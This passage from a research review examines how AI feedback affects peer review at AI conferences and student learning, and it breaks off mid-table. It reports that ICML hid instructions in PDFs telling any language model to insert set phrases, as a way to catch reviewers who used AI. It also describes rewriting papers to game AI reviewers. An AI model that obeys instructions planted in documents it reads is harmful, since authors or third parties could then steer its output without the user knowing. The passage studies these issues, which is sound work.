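Feedback also rarely has an agreed right answer. A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion may learn of the mistake from further tests, but an editor who accepts a paper with a flaw the reviewer missed may never find out. The editor therefore has less chance to learn how much to trust the reviewer.

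The physicians in these experiments were seeing each case for the first time, much like an editor or reviewer opening a manuscript. An author has worked on the manuscript for months and has firm views about it before any AI comments arrive. If people defer more to advice they see before forming their own view, authors should resist wrong comments better than editors do, but they may also reject more of the right ones.

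## Evidence from live peer review

Studies of live peer review can show what happens when reviewers decide for themselves how to use AI and their reviews affect people's careers. Their weakness is that nobody has a list of the real flaws in thousands of new submissions, so most of the studies record how reviews changed, how people rated them and which papers the conference accepted. The main studies come from AI conferences, where submissions have grown faster than the supply of qualified reviewers.

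### How much reviewers use AI

In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, 53% of reviewers said they had used AI in peer review. That use could range from correcting grammar to having a model write the whole review.

Software that detects AI-written text can help separate these uses. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) sorted the reviews for ICLR 2026 into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. He classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated, and more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector but published its results for anyone to inspect.

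To measure false alarms, Emi ran the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It mistook about 1 in 1,000 of them for lightly edited text and none for fully AI-generated text, so very few of the 15,899 reviews can have been written without AI. But this test could not include reviews that a person wrote and ChatGPT then polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified polished human reviews as machine-written. Some of the 21% may therefore be a person's criticisms reworded by a model. ICLR allows reviewers to use a language model if they disclose it and take responsibility for its output.

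NeurIPS (2026) similarly warns that a Pangram score of 100% for a paper means that the detector found AI-generated text in every section it examined, not that AI wrote every word.

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 28,028 ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance, and that almost half of the papers received at least one such review. They used a different detector, GPTZero, and subtracted its false-alarm rate of about 1.7%, measured on reviews from before ChatGPT. The 15.8% is a minimum because they did not correct for AI reviews that the detector missed. It also includes partly AI-written reviews, so comparing it with the 21% for 2026 would understate the growth in AI use.

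### AI suggestions for reviewers at ICLR 2025

In a randomised trial, ICLR 2025 offered reviewers AI suggestions for improving their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not meant to add criticisms of its own.

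The system made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two each produced a list of suggestions from the paper and the review, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty suggestions, and a fifth formatted the rest. Automated tests then checked that the suggestions were constructive and did more than repeat the review. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

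The organisers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews, and the system sent suggestions on 18,946 of them. Most of the other selected reviews needed none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group, so about a third of the revisions would probably have happened without the suggestions. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words.

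Thakkar and colleagues tested whether revised reviews were better using 100 examples from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Two AI researchers compared each review before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Length is unlikely to explain such a large preference, since padding had a much smaller effect in the NeurIPS trial. But the result applies only to reviewers who followed most of the advice. There was no similar comparison for reviewers who revised without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The comparison was also meant to test whether the reviews were clearer, more specific and more useful to authors, not whether their criticisms were right.

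In one published example, a reviewer complained that a paper on classifying images did not cover other visual tasks. The AI system suggested two questions about how the method might extend to those tasks, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The review became more specific, but an area chair could easily take the added detail as a sign that the reviewer had thought harder about the paper. In another example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

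The second kind of help bears more directly on substance, because it stops reviewers from requesting results that are already in the paper. The system rarely offered it, since the designers required it to be certain that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper and to quote the passage that proved it. The vast majority of its suggestions were to make vague comments more specific and better justified, which could make a sound criticism more useful but could also make a mistaken one more convincing.

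Authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers selected to receive suggestions (855 words against 807), and those reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* says the system's goal is to improve discussion, not to argue for or against a paper. Longer replies could also mean that the reviews demanded more work.

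ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference could be due to chance, since the data from about 11,500 papers are consistent with anything from a very small decrease to an increase of about three percentage points.

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026), Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had taken part. The reviewers found the suggestions relevant but questioned how much substance they added. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. They had already written their reviews when the suggestions arrived, which may have made the suggestions easier to resist.

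### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 tested policies on AI use rather than a particular AI tool. Its conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and related research and to polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

The organisers randomised both papers and reviewers. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The table compares these two groups. Its last row shows area chairs' ratings of the reviews, adjusted for how generous each chair was.

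| Average outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Paper score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer and received slightly higher ratings, by 0.08 points. That difference fell to 0.04 points when the researchers adjusted for length. Length may therefore explain about half of the difference, but the analysis was exploratory, and longer reviews may also have been better.

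The organisers also took some reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and randomly assigned them to one. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, reviewers under the permissive policy wrote about 5.5% more but gave almost identical scores. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally, although the margin of error included the small lead found in the comparison of papers.

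### Why a null result for policy is not a null result for AI

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one banned use. In the permissive group, 24.2% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of a review, and 14.8% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Respondents often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits.

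These figures may be too low. The survey excluded reviewers whom the conference had caught breaking the policy, and 41% of respondents had won ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Pangram's software classified as human-written only 48.2% of sampled reviews by people randomly assigned to the conservative policy and 35.4% of those by people assigned to the permissive policy.

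By that measure, the policy changed AI involvement in only about 13% of reviews. Any effect of AI on those reviews would appear much smaller in the comparison between policies. If the policy influenced reviews only by changing AI use, then

effect of AI use = effect of the policy ÷ change in the share of reviews involving AI.

The 95% confidence interval for the policy's effect on scores ran from about −0.07 to 0.07. If the policy changed AI use by 13 percentage points, dividing by 0.13 shows that AI involvement could have raised or lowered scores by up to about half a point on a 6-point scale without the trial detecting it. However, 91.5% of the permissive group reported using a model in the survey, which suggests that the policy changed use by 69 percentage points. In that case, the possible effect shrinks to about a tenth of a point in either direction. Neither measure of use is accurate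 enough to settle which range is closer to the truth.

The trial also compared a ban on AI with permission to use it for reading and polishing, so even with perfect compliance it could not have shown what happens when a model supplies the criticisms.

ICML tried to catch violations by hiding instructions in the PDFs that told any language model given the paper to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. The check had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing even one false accusation across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. It flagged about 1.5% of them, and ICML rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. The gap between that 1.5% and the 22.5% who admitted using a model shows how much a precise check can miss when it detects only one kind of use.

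### Reviewers' opinions of their own AI use

In the survey of ICML reviewers who had used AI, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, 76.3% that it had saved them time and 57.2% that it had made them more confident in their evaluations. 83.7% said they had checked its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully", and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews.

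The randomised comparisons give little support for such large benefits. Reviewers under the two policies reported almost the same confidence, and area chairs who compared their reviews of the same papers rated them about equally. The diluted contrast between policies could hide a real improvement, and the survey respondents were not a random sample. But *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* also cites an earlier experiment that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews, where quality was judged partly by whether the reviews' claims were true and supported.

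<br>

Some users noticed that AI had affected more than their wording. One said they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and others felt less ownership of their reviews. However, 68.6% reported no change in ownership, and 20.3% reported an increase.

Area chairs use AI too. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used a language model for their duties, and almost half of those who described their use had used it to combine the views of several reviewers. An area chair who reads only such a summary may never notice if the model leaves out one reviewer's serious objection.

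### A labelled AI review for every AAAI paper

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added AI reviews openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system based on GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review, in less than a day and for under $1 each. The system examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews were labelled as AI-generated, contained no scores or recommendations, and did not replace any human reviewers.

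Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about AI and human reviews, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondents had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54), and AI reviews also scored 0.48 points higher on thoroughness. On the other three criteria, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely than human reviews to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

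Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. This may be because authors tend to mark down reviews that reject their work, and at AAAI only the human reviewers gave verdicts. But authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI. They also chose whether to take part, so enthusiasts and critics may both have been more likely to reply.

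In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow understanding of the field. Some warned that AI reviews could mislead reviewers and decision-makers, although the pilot did not measure whether this had happened.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. This suggests that most did not simply defer to it, but people often fail to recognise their own reliance, like the pilots who shut down their engines. The answers also do not show whether the changes were for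 the better.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference. They used a language model to plant 783 errors, one in each altered copy of a paper, and compared the full system's reviews with those produced by a single prompt. They also used a language model to check whether each review identified the error.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
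|---|---|---|
| Problem, claims and contribution | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation methods | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance and related research | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

The full system was much better than the single prompt but still missed more than a third of the errors. It was weakest on significance, which was also the subject of the most common written complaint. The significance stage found 53% of the errors in that area, but fewer appeared in the final reviews. When it wrote those reviews, the system therefore omitted some flaws it had already found, and authors could not have known about them.

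### Higher scores from AI-assisted reviews

Most AI reviews carry no label, and many include a score that counts towards the decision. Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers, so that differences between papers could not affect the result. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.14 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

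Russo Latona and colleagues then compared acceptance rates. They matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a similar paper with only human reviews and identical scores from the other reviewers. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 plus an AI-assisted review was matched to one with human scores of 5 and 6 plus a third human review with any score. They found that papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

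We would expect this if AI-assisted reviews were slightly too generous, since a higher score matters most to a paper near the threshold. However, reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Those who used it may be busier, less expert or more lenient than others, and might have given higher scores even without it. Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores at ICLR 2026, but that comparison has the same problem.

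The ICML trial doesn't rule out an effect of this size. If the policy changed AI involvement in 13% of reviews, a 0.14-point effect would produce a difference of about 0.02 points between the two policies. That is well within the trial's margin of error, even before allowing for ICML's shorter scale.

Russo Latona and colleagues say they did not measure the quality of the reviews. Some careless reviewers may have replaced a few lines with several fluent paragraphs. In that case, AI could change a decision by making a weak judgment look better supported, even if it made the reviewer's judgment no worse.

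### Similar reviews and weaker predictions

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews, partly because AI reviews are too much alike. They measured similarity by converting each review into a set of numbers representing its content and wording, then comparing those numbers. Identical texts score 1.

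In live reviews from ICLR 2026, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers were slightly more similar to each other than other reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. The difference was much larger when Baumann and colleagues generated new reviews of 60 papers. Reviews of different papers by GPT-5.1 had a similarity of 0.646, and those by Claude 0.553, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Reviewers at a real conference use many models and prompts, which may explain why their AI reviews varied more.

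The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. The measure partly reflects writing style, but the difference between AI and human reviews grew when Baumann and colleagues kept only the sections on weaknesses and questions. The expert audit compared individual criticisms and also found that AI reviewers repeated one another more often than humans did.

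Baumann and colleagues then tested how well review scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for AI scores was 71.0%.

This does not show that each AI score was less informative. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and only about a fifth of all reviews were fully AI-generated, so the human average usually combined several scores and the AI average often only one. Averaging reduces noise. The area chairs had also seen the reviews before deciding and may have discounted those that seemed AI-written. If they did, they were less vulnerable to false confidence than the volunteers in the padding trial.

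### Rewriting papers to please AI reviewers

Authors can exploit an AI reviewer's preferences. Baumann and colleagues gave language models the source text of 60 papers, along with an AI review of each, and asked for rewrites. They used four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents and involved no new experiments.

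Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewriters added cautious words ("may", "suggests") and emphatic ones ("strong", "robust"). Some also added interpretations that the results did not support. Baumann and colleagues call the practice "paper laundering", because the score improves while the science stays the same. Clearer writing can legitimately raise a score, though, and Baumann and colleagues did not ask human experts whether the new versions were better. The unsupported interpretations are stronger evidence of a problem, since a careful reviewer should have marked the papers down for them.

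It is unclear how much rewriting a paper with AI would raise its scores from the mix of human and AI reviewers at a real conference. In Emi's data, papers containing more AI-generated text received lower scores, perhaps because their authors had also put less effort into the research. An author who uses the same model to check and rewrite a paper may still be misled, because the model could score the new version higher for its wording and the author could take that as evidence that the paper's problems are gone.

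### Which flawed papers got in

None of these studies measured whether shallow AI reviews led a conference to accept more flawed papers. That could happen without changing the acceptance rate. Suppose a conference accepts 265 of 1,000 papers, and 50 of the accepted papers have a serious flaw. If polished but incomplete reviews lead it to accept 20 more flawed papers in place of 20 sound ones, it accepts 70 flawed papers, but its acceptance rate is still 26.5%. The average review score might not change either.

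The ICLR and ICML trials compared acceptance rates, not the soundness of the accepted papers. At AAAI-26, every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. Russo Latona and colleagues found more acceptances among papers with AI-assisted reviews, but harsher human reviewers might have wrongly rejected some of those papers. Baumann and colleagues used the conference's decisions as the standard, so they could not tell when a decision was wrong.

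Baumann and colleagues also describe two newer experiments. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, shows authors an AI review after they have replied to the human ones and asks them how accurate and relevant it is. Random assignment at NeurIPS prevents reviewers from choosing their own group, but area chairs can still mistake polish for substance. At EMNLP the AI reviews play no part in the decision, so the experiment can't show whether relying on them would have let flawed papers through.

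## Studies that compare what learners think of AI feedback with what they learn

It is easier to test what students learned from feedback than what authors learned from a conference review. Education researchers can separately measure whether students like AI feedback, whether it improves the draft it was about, and how well students later do on a new task without it. Clear instructions for changing a draft are pleasant to receive and easy to follow, so students could like the feedback and produce better drafts without learning much.

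### Practising with an AI tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment. It involved nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

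The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only notes and a textbook. A second could also use GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. In the table, the score for each AI group is the textbook group's average plus the tool's estimated effect.

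| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score | How students thought the exam had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% | About the same as the textbook group |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% | Better than the textbook group |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, yet its users did not report having learned less than the textbook group. GPT Tutor's users did no better in the exam than the textbook group but thought they had. Students could not know how they would have done with a different kind of practice, and the AI groups had just solved more practice problems than they could have alone, which probably misled them.

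The size of the harm is a little uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance. In that comparison, the loss from GPT Base is 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.4, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Wrong answers from GPT-4 don't seem to explain the loss. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors of logic lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mostly copied the answers they got. If so, a more accurate model would not remove the problem. GPT Tutor avoided the loss, but it differed from GPT Base both in having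 the solutions and in withholding them from students, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences.

GPT Base helped students solve problems and did not comment on finished work, so the result applies most directly to feedback that supplies a corrected version, which students can copy as they could copy answers from GPT Base.

### Better drafts and later work

Trials of written feedback show a similar gap between assisted and unassisted work. Han and Wang (2026), in *Revising with Humans and AI*, followed 109 students in three English classes at a Chinese university for six weeks. One class received comments from a teacher, one from an AI model, and one from each in turn. When students revised the essays they had comments on, the AI class beat the teacher's class by 0.96 standard deviations on the first essay and 0.58 on the second. On a new essay at the end,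 the teacher's class was ahead by 0.59.

Students valued the AI feedback for being efficient, comprehensive and consistent. A comprehensive list is very useful for revising a draft, because students can fix each problem on it, but it may give them little reason to work out the general rule. Differences between the classes could also have contributed, since only one class received each type of feedback. But a class that was better at English would have been ahead on the new essay too.

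Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested AI suggestions that students saw only after a person had approved them. In an American economics course with 354 students, teaching assistants wrote comments either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept, edit or ignore. The two groups swapped for the second assignment. Students' revisions were half a standard deviation better when the teaching assistants had suggestions, but scores on a quiz after the revision did not differ significantly (59% with suggestions and 56% without).

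GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, so students may have gained marks just for following them. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgments, which makes a large error less likely. The quiz analysis compared students whose revisions were equally good, so it left out any learning that came from revising better. But Lu and colleagues' estimates suggest that this learning would add less than half a percentage point.

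*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarises several randomised trials from 2024 and 2025. Three of them recorded students' opinions and later tested the students without AI feedback.

| Trial | Comparison | Opinion of the AI feedback | Later work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pankiewicz and Baker | 248 programming students, with or without GPT-4o's comments on error messages | 81% found it very or extremely useful | No higher scores, but 27 minutes instead of 33 |
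| Jennifer Meyer and colleagues | 459 secondary students learning English, with GPT-3.5's comments or only an instruction to revise | More useful than the instruction, by 1.19 standard deviations | No significant gain on a new essay (0.13 standard deviations) |
| Kinder and colleagues | 269 trainee teachers, with GPT-4's comments on their answer or a fixed explanation by experts | More useful and more interesting | Slightly better reasons, but no more correct decisions |

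High ratings are sometimes justified. Pankiewicz and Baker's students also reported less confusion and frustration, and a tool that reduces frustration is useful even if it doesn't raise test scores. Meyer's students had good reason to prefer real comments to a bare instruction to revise. Still, those comments improved the revised essays by only 0.19 standard deviations, which is probably less than a school that chose the tool for its ratings would expect.

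Kinder's trial is the most encouraging of the three, because the trainees justified their decisions better on a new case. They also wrote longer answers, and the effect on length was about ten times the effect on quality. Zhou and colleagues ran another programming trial, in which 257 students did slightly better while they had GPT-4's comments, but almost all the benefits disappeared when the comments stopped.

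AI help sometimes produces measurable learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a study in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with ChatGPT's hints, a human tutor's hints or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not significant. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 students, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class. The students' own reports also favoured the tutor, so their opinions matched what they learned.

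How helpful students consider human feedback is also only weakly related to how much it helps them, according to research that predates language models. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies by Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback. Students rated AI feedback 0.20 standard deviations lower, but the data fit anything from 0.67 lower to 0.27 higher. Individual results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one course.

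Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, tested more strictly whether AI and teacher feedback work equally well. They randomly assigned 312 Chinese undergraduates to AI comments, a teacher's comments or no real feedback, and analysed the 287 who finished. AI and teacher comments improved revised essays by almost the same amount (0.60 and 0.59 standard deviations), and the data ruled out a difference of more than 0.35 in either direction. The teacher's comments left students more motivated. However, the trial ended with the revision, the stage at which the AI class in Han and Wang's study was still ahead.

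### Consistently good or occasionally great

Chen and colleagues' own study, from August 2026, compared the quality of comments but did not measure what students did with them. Students in an introductory programming course had explained in plain English what a short piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 answers, and OpenAI's o1 model commented on all 90. Three of the researchers then scored the 360 comments without knowing who or what had written them.

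Each comment could earn up to two points for each of five things: recognising what the student had got right, naming an important error, offering guidance, not revealing the answer, and sounding like a conversation. For example, one assistant told a student to think at a higher level, then added that the function always prints the smaller number first. The comment got full marks for guidance and none for keeping the answer hidden. Bastani's experiment helps explain why hiding the answer matters, though a student in a hurry might well prefer the comment that gives it.

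o1 averaged 8.50 out of 10. Two assistants did better, averaging 9.63 and 8.67, and the weakest averaged 5.97. About 79% of o1's comments scored 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants', but every assistant sometimes beat o1. Length explained only part of the difference. The best assistant and o1 both wrote just over 60 words per comment, while the assistant who wrote the most averaged 83 words per comment and scored 7.80.

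A comment could earn full marks for naming errors if it named just one important error, so the scores don't measure how often o1 missed a second. A student who fixed the error it named might assume that the rest of the answer was right. Chen and colleagues describe an older study by Balse and colleagues that did count missed errors. GPT-3.5 explained the errors in 30 student programs and found at least one error in 28 of them. But 15 explanations contained a false statement, 10 missed an error, and only 10 were completely correct. Teaching assistants, who didn't know the source of each explanation, ranked GPT-3.5 almost level with the best human writer. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the human explanations may also have contained errors, but the ranking gave little indication of how many mistakes GPT-3.5 had made.

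Chen and colleagues also had o1 score all the comments. It scored its own comments higher than the researchers did, and the assistants' comments lower. The researchers scored assistant 7 far above assistant 6 (9.63 against 7.03), while o1 scored the two roughly equally. It also scored assistant 6, who often failed to mention what students had got right, above assistant 4, to whom the researchers gave 8.67.

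A preference for its own writing can't explain how o1 ranked the human assistants. Differences between the student answers each assistant received can't explain it either, because the researchers and o1 scored the same comments. A course that used a judge like o1 to decide which assistants needed training could pick the wrong ones, even if humans wrote all the feedback.

### Wrong feedback that sounds right

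In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reviews AI feedback before students see it. They draw on earlier research into language models' errors to distinguish three ways feedback can sound authoritative but be false.

- It misreads the student's work or the assignment, for instance by asking for a conclusion that the essay already has.
- It contradicts itself, perhaps by praising a paragraph as concise and later telling the student to shorten it.
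- It gets the subject wrong, for instance by teaching a grammar rule that doesn't exist.

Students are more likely to catch some of these errors than others. Someone who wrote a conclusion knows it is there, and a careful reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. A false rule is much harder to catch, because the student may be asking for feedback because they don't know the real one. Squires's nonexistent crash and the false criticism of the air-pollution paper were both misreadings, but false statements about the subject are likely to be the most dangerous errors for a beginner.

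Accurate feedback can also fail to help because it is vague, misses the purpose of the assignment or gives the student nothing to do next. The DeanLLM reviewers scored feedback on 16 separate qualities, including these and whether it made false statements. The human experts tended to judge each piece of feedback as a whole, whereas a language model separated the qualities more mechanically. A clear and friendly tone could raise the marks for accuracy if a good overall impression raises every mark. Qian and colleagues did not test this, since they did not vary the tone, and they used artificial student submissions in computer science.

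### Does it matter who students think wrote it?

Telling students whether feedback came from AI or a human can change how much they trust it without helping them tell good comments from bad ones. *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) compared experts' judgments of AI and human feedback with those of 472 science and engineering students. The experts judged the two kinds of feedback to be of similar quality. The students' ratings depended largely on how credible they considered the provider, not on the quality of the feedback.

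An earlier study by the same group found that students lowered their ratings of feedback after learning that AI had written it. Chen and colleagues describe weaker evidence from an experiment by Rüdian and colleagues, in which 32 trainee teachers received comments from either a teacher or a language model, without knowing which. The trainees found the two about equally helpful, and only 13 of the 22 who guessed the source were right. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

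Students may spend more time on a task when they think a person wrote their feedback, even if they don't rate the feedback as more helpful. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 people an online programming tutorial with comments from Claude Sonnet 4. They told some participants that a human teaching assistant had written the comments. Those who believed this, or weren't sure, spent 28% more time on each part of the tutorial than people whose comments were labeled as AI and arrived after the same delay. The two groups' ratings of the comments' helpfulness did not differ significantly (4.44 and 4.21 out of 5).

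But 46% of the people given the human label did not believe it. They skimmed the comments more often than anyone else (26%, against 7–10% in the other groups) and wrote simpler programs than people who knew they were dealing with AI. The labels were assigned at random but belief was not, so believers may have been keener from the start, though Morris and Maes found no such difference in the background questions they asked. The difference in time also failed the stricter test they had set in advance. Even so, teachers who pass off AI comments as their own risk that students will notice and stop reading closely.

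Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students who didn't know the source of comments on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of those from AI and less than 20% of those from their instructors. The students evidently noticed some difference, but a rejected comment wasn't necessarily wrong.

### Are beginners the easiest to mislead?

Beginners have the most to gain from feedback but are the least able to check it. This argument is persuasive, and it fits Dratsch's experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones but still misled them. Classroom evidence is less clear. In Nazaretsky and colleagues' study, perceived credibility drove ratings at every academic level. But academic level is a rough measure of expertise, since a master's student can be a beginner in a new subject.

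Students also miss errors for reasons other than lack of knowledge. The Turkish students knew arithmetic well and should have caught GPT Base's calculation errors more easily than its logical errors, yet both kinds lowered their practice scores by similar amounts. Either they weren't reading the solutions or they didn't think checking was worth the trouble, and knowing more mathematics would not have helped.

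Students with lower previous grades gained more from GPT Base during practice (about 18 points, against 10 for the rest), but the harm to exam scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Weaker students may therefore have had a more misleading picture of their progress. Bastani and colleagues surveyed students' beliefs but did not report them separately by grades, so it is unknown whether weaker students were also more overconfident.

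A direct test would plant the same errors in feedback for beginners and advanced students, then record which errors each group followed. It would also need to leave important comments out of some of the feedback, because a beginner who gets no comment on a mistaken idea has no reason to doubt it, while a more advanced student might notice the mistake without help.

### What short trials and surveys can't settle

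Bastani's exam came at the end of the same session as the practice, so it can't show whether the loss would have grown over a year or disappeared once students learned that copying didn't help them in exams. A short trial can also miss benefits. The economics students' quiz scores didn't improve, and Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because the students had about one chance to practise each idea while revising.

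Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, collected 2,988 appraisals from 283 Estonian students, who mostly found AI feedback helpful. About a tenth thought it unhelpful, and more did so towards the end of the semester. The students may have become better at recognising weak advice, their essays may have improved until the advice had little to add, or they may have grown tired of the exercise. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate measures of the feedback's quality and the students' unaided writing.

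Many of these trials used tools based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models might produce different results. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, or between short and long interventions. However, it discusses only ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, and it covers many uses of AI besides feedback.

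## Trials of ways to reduce false confidence

Making readers more suspicious of AI feedback helps only if they reject bad advice more readily than good advice. A useful trial therefore records people's decisions both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Forcing people to think first, linking to sources and adding a disclaimer have each changed decisions in at least one trial. Other studies show only that people reported a change in how much they trusted the AI, or that the feedback itself improved. Most used quizzes, puzzles or short writing tasks, so their results may not apply to manuscript reviews.

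### Judging first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. It is meant to counter mental shortcuts and anchoring. Doctors already use such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a replacement. In a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and so made a wrong suggestion. People could see why by comparing its list with the photograph. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw them only after answering the question, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

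| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
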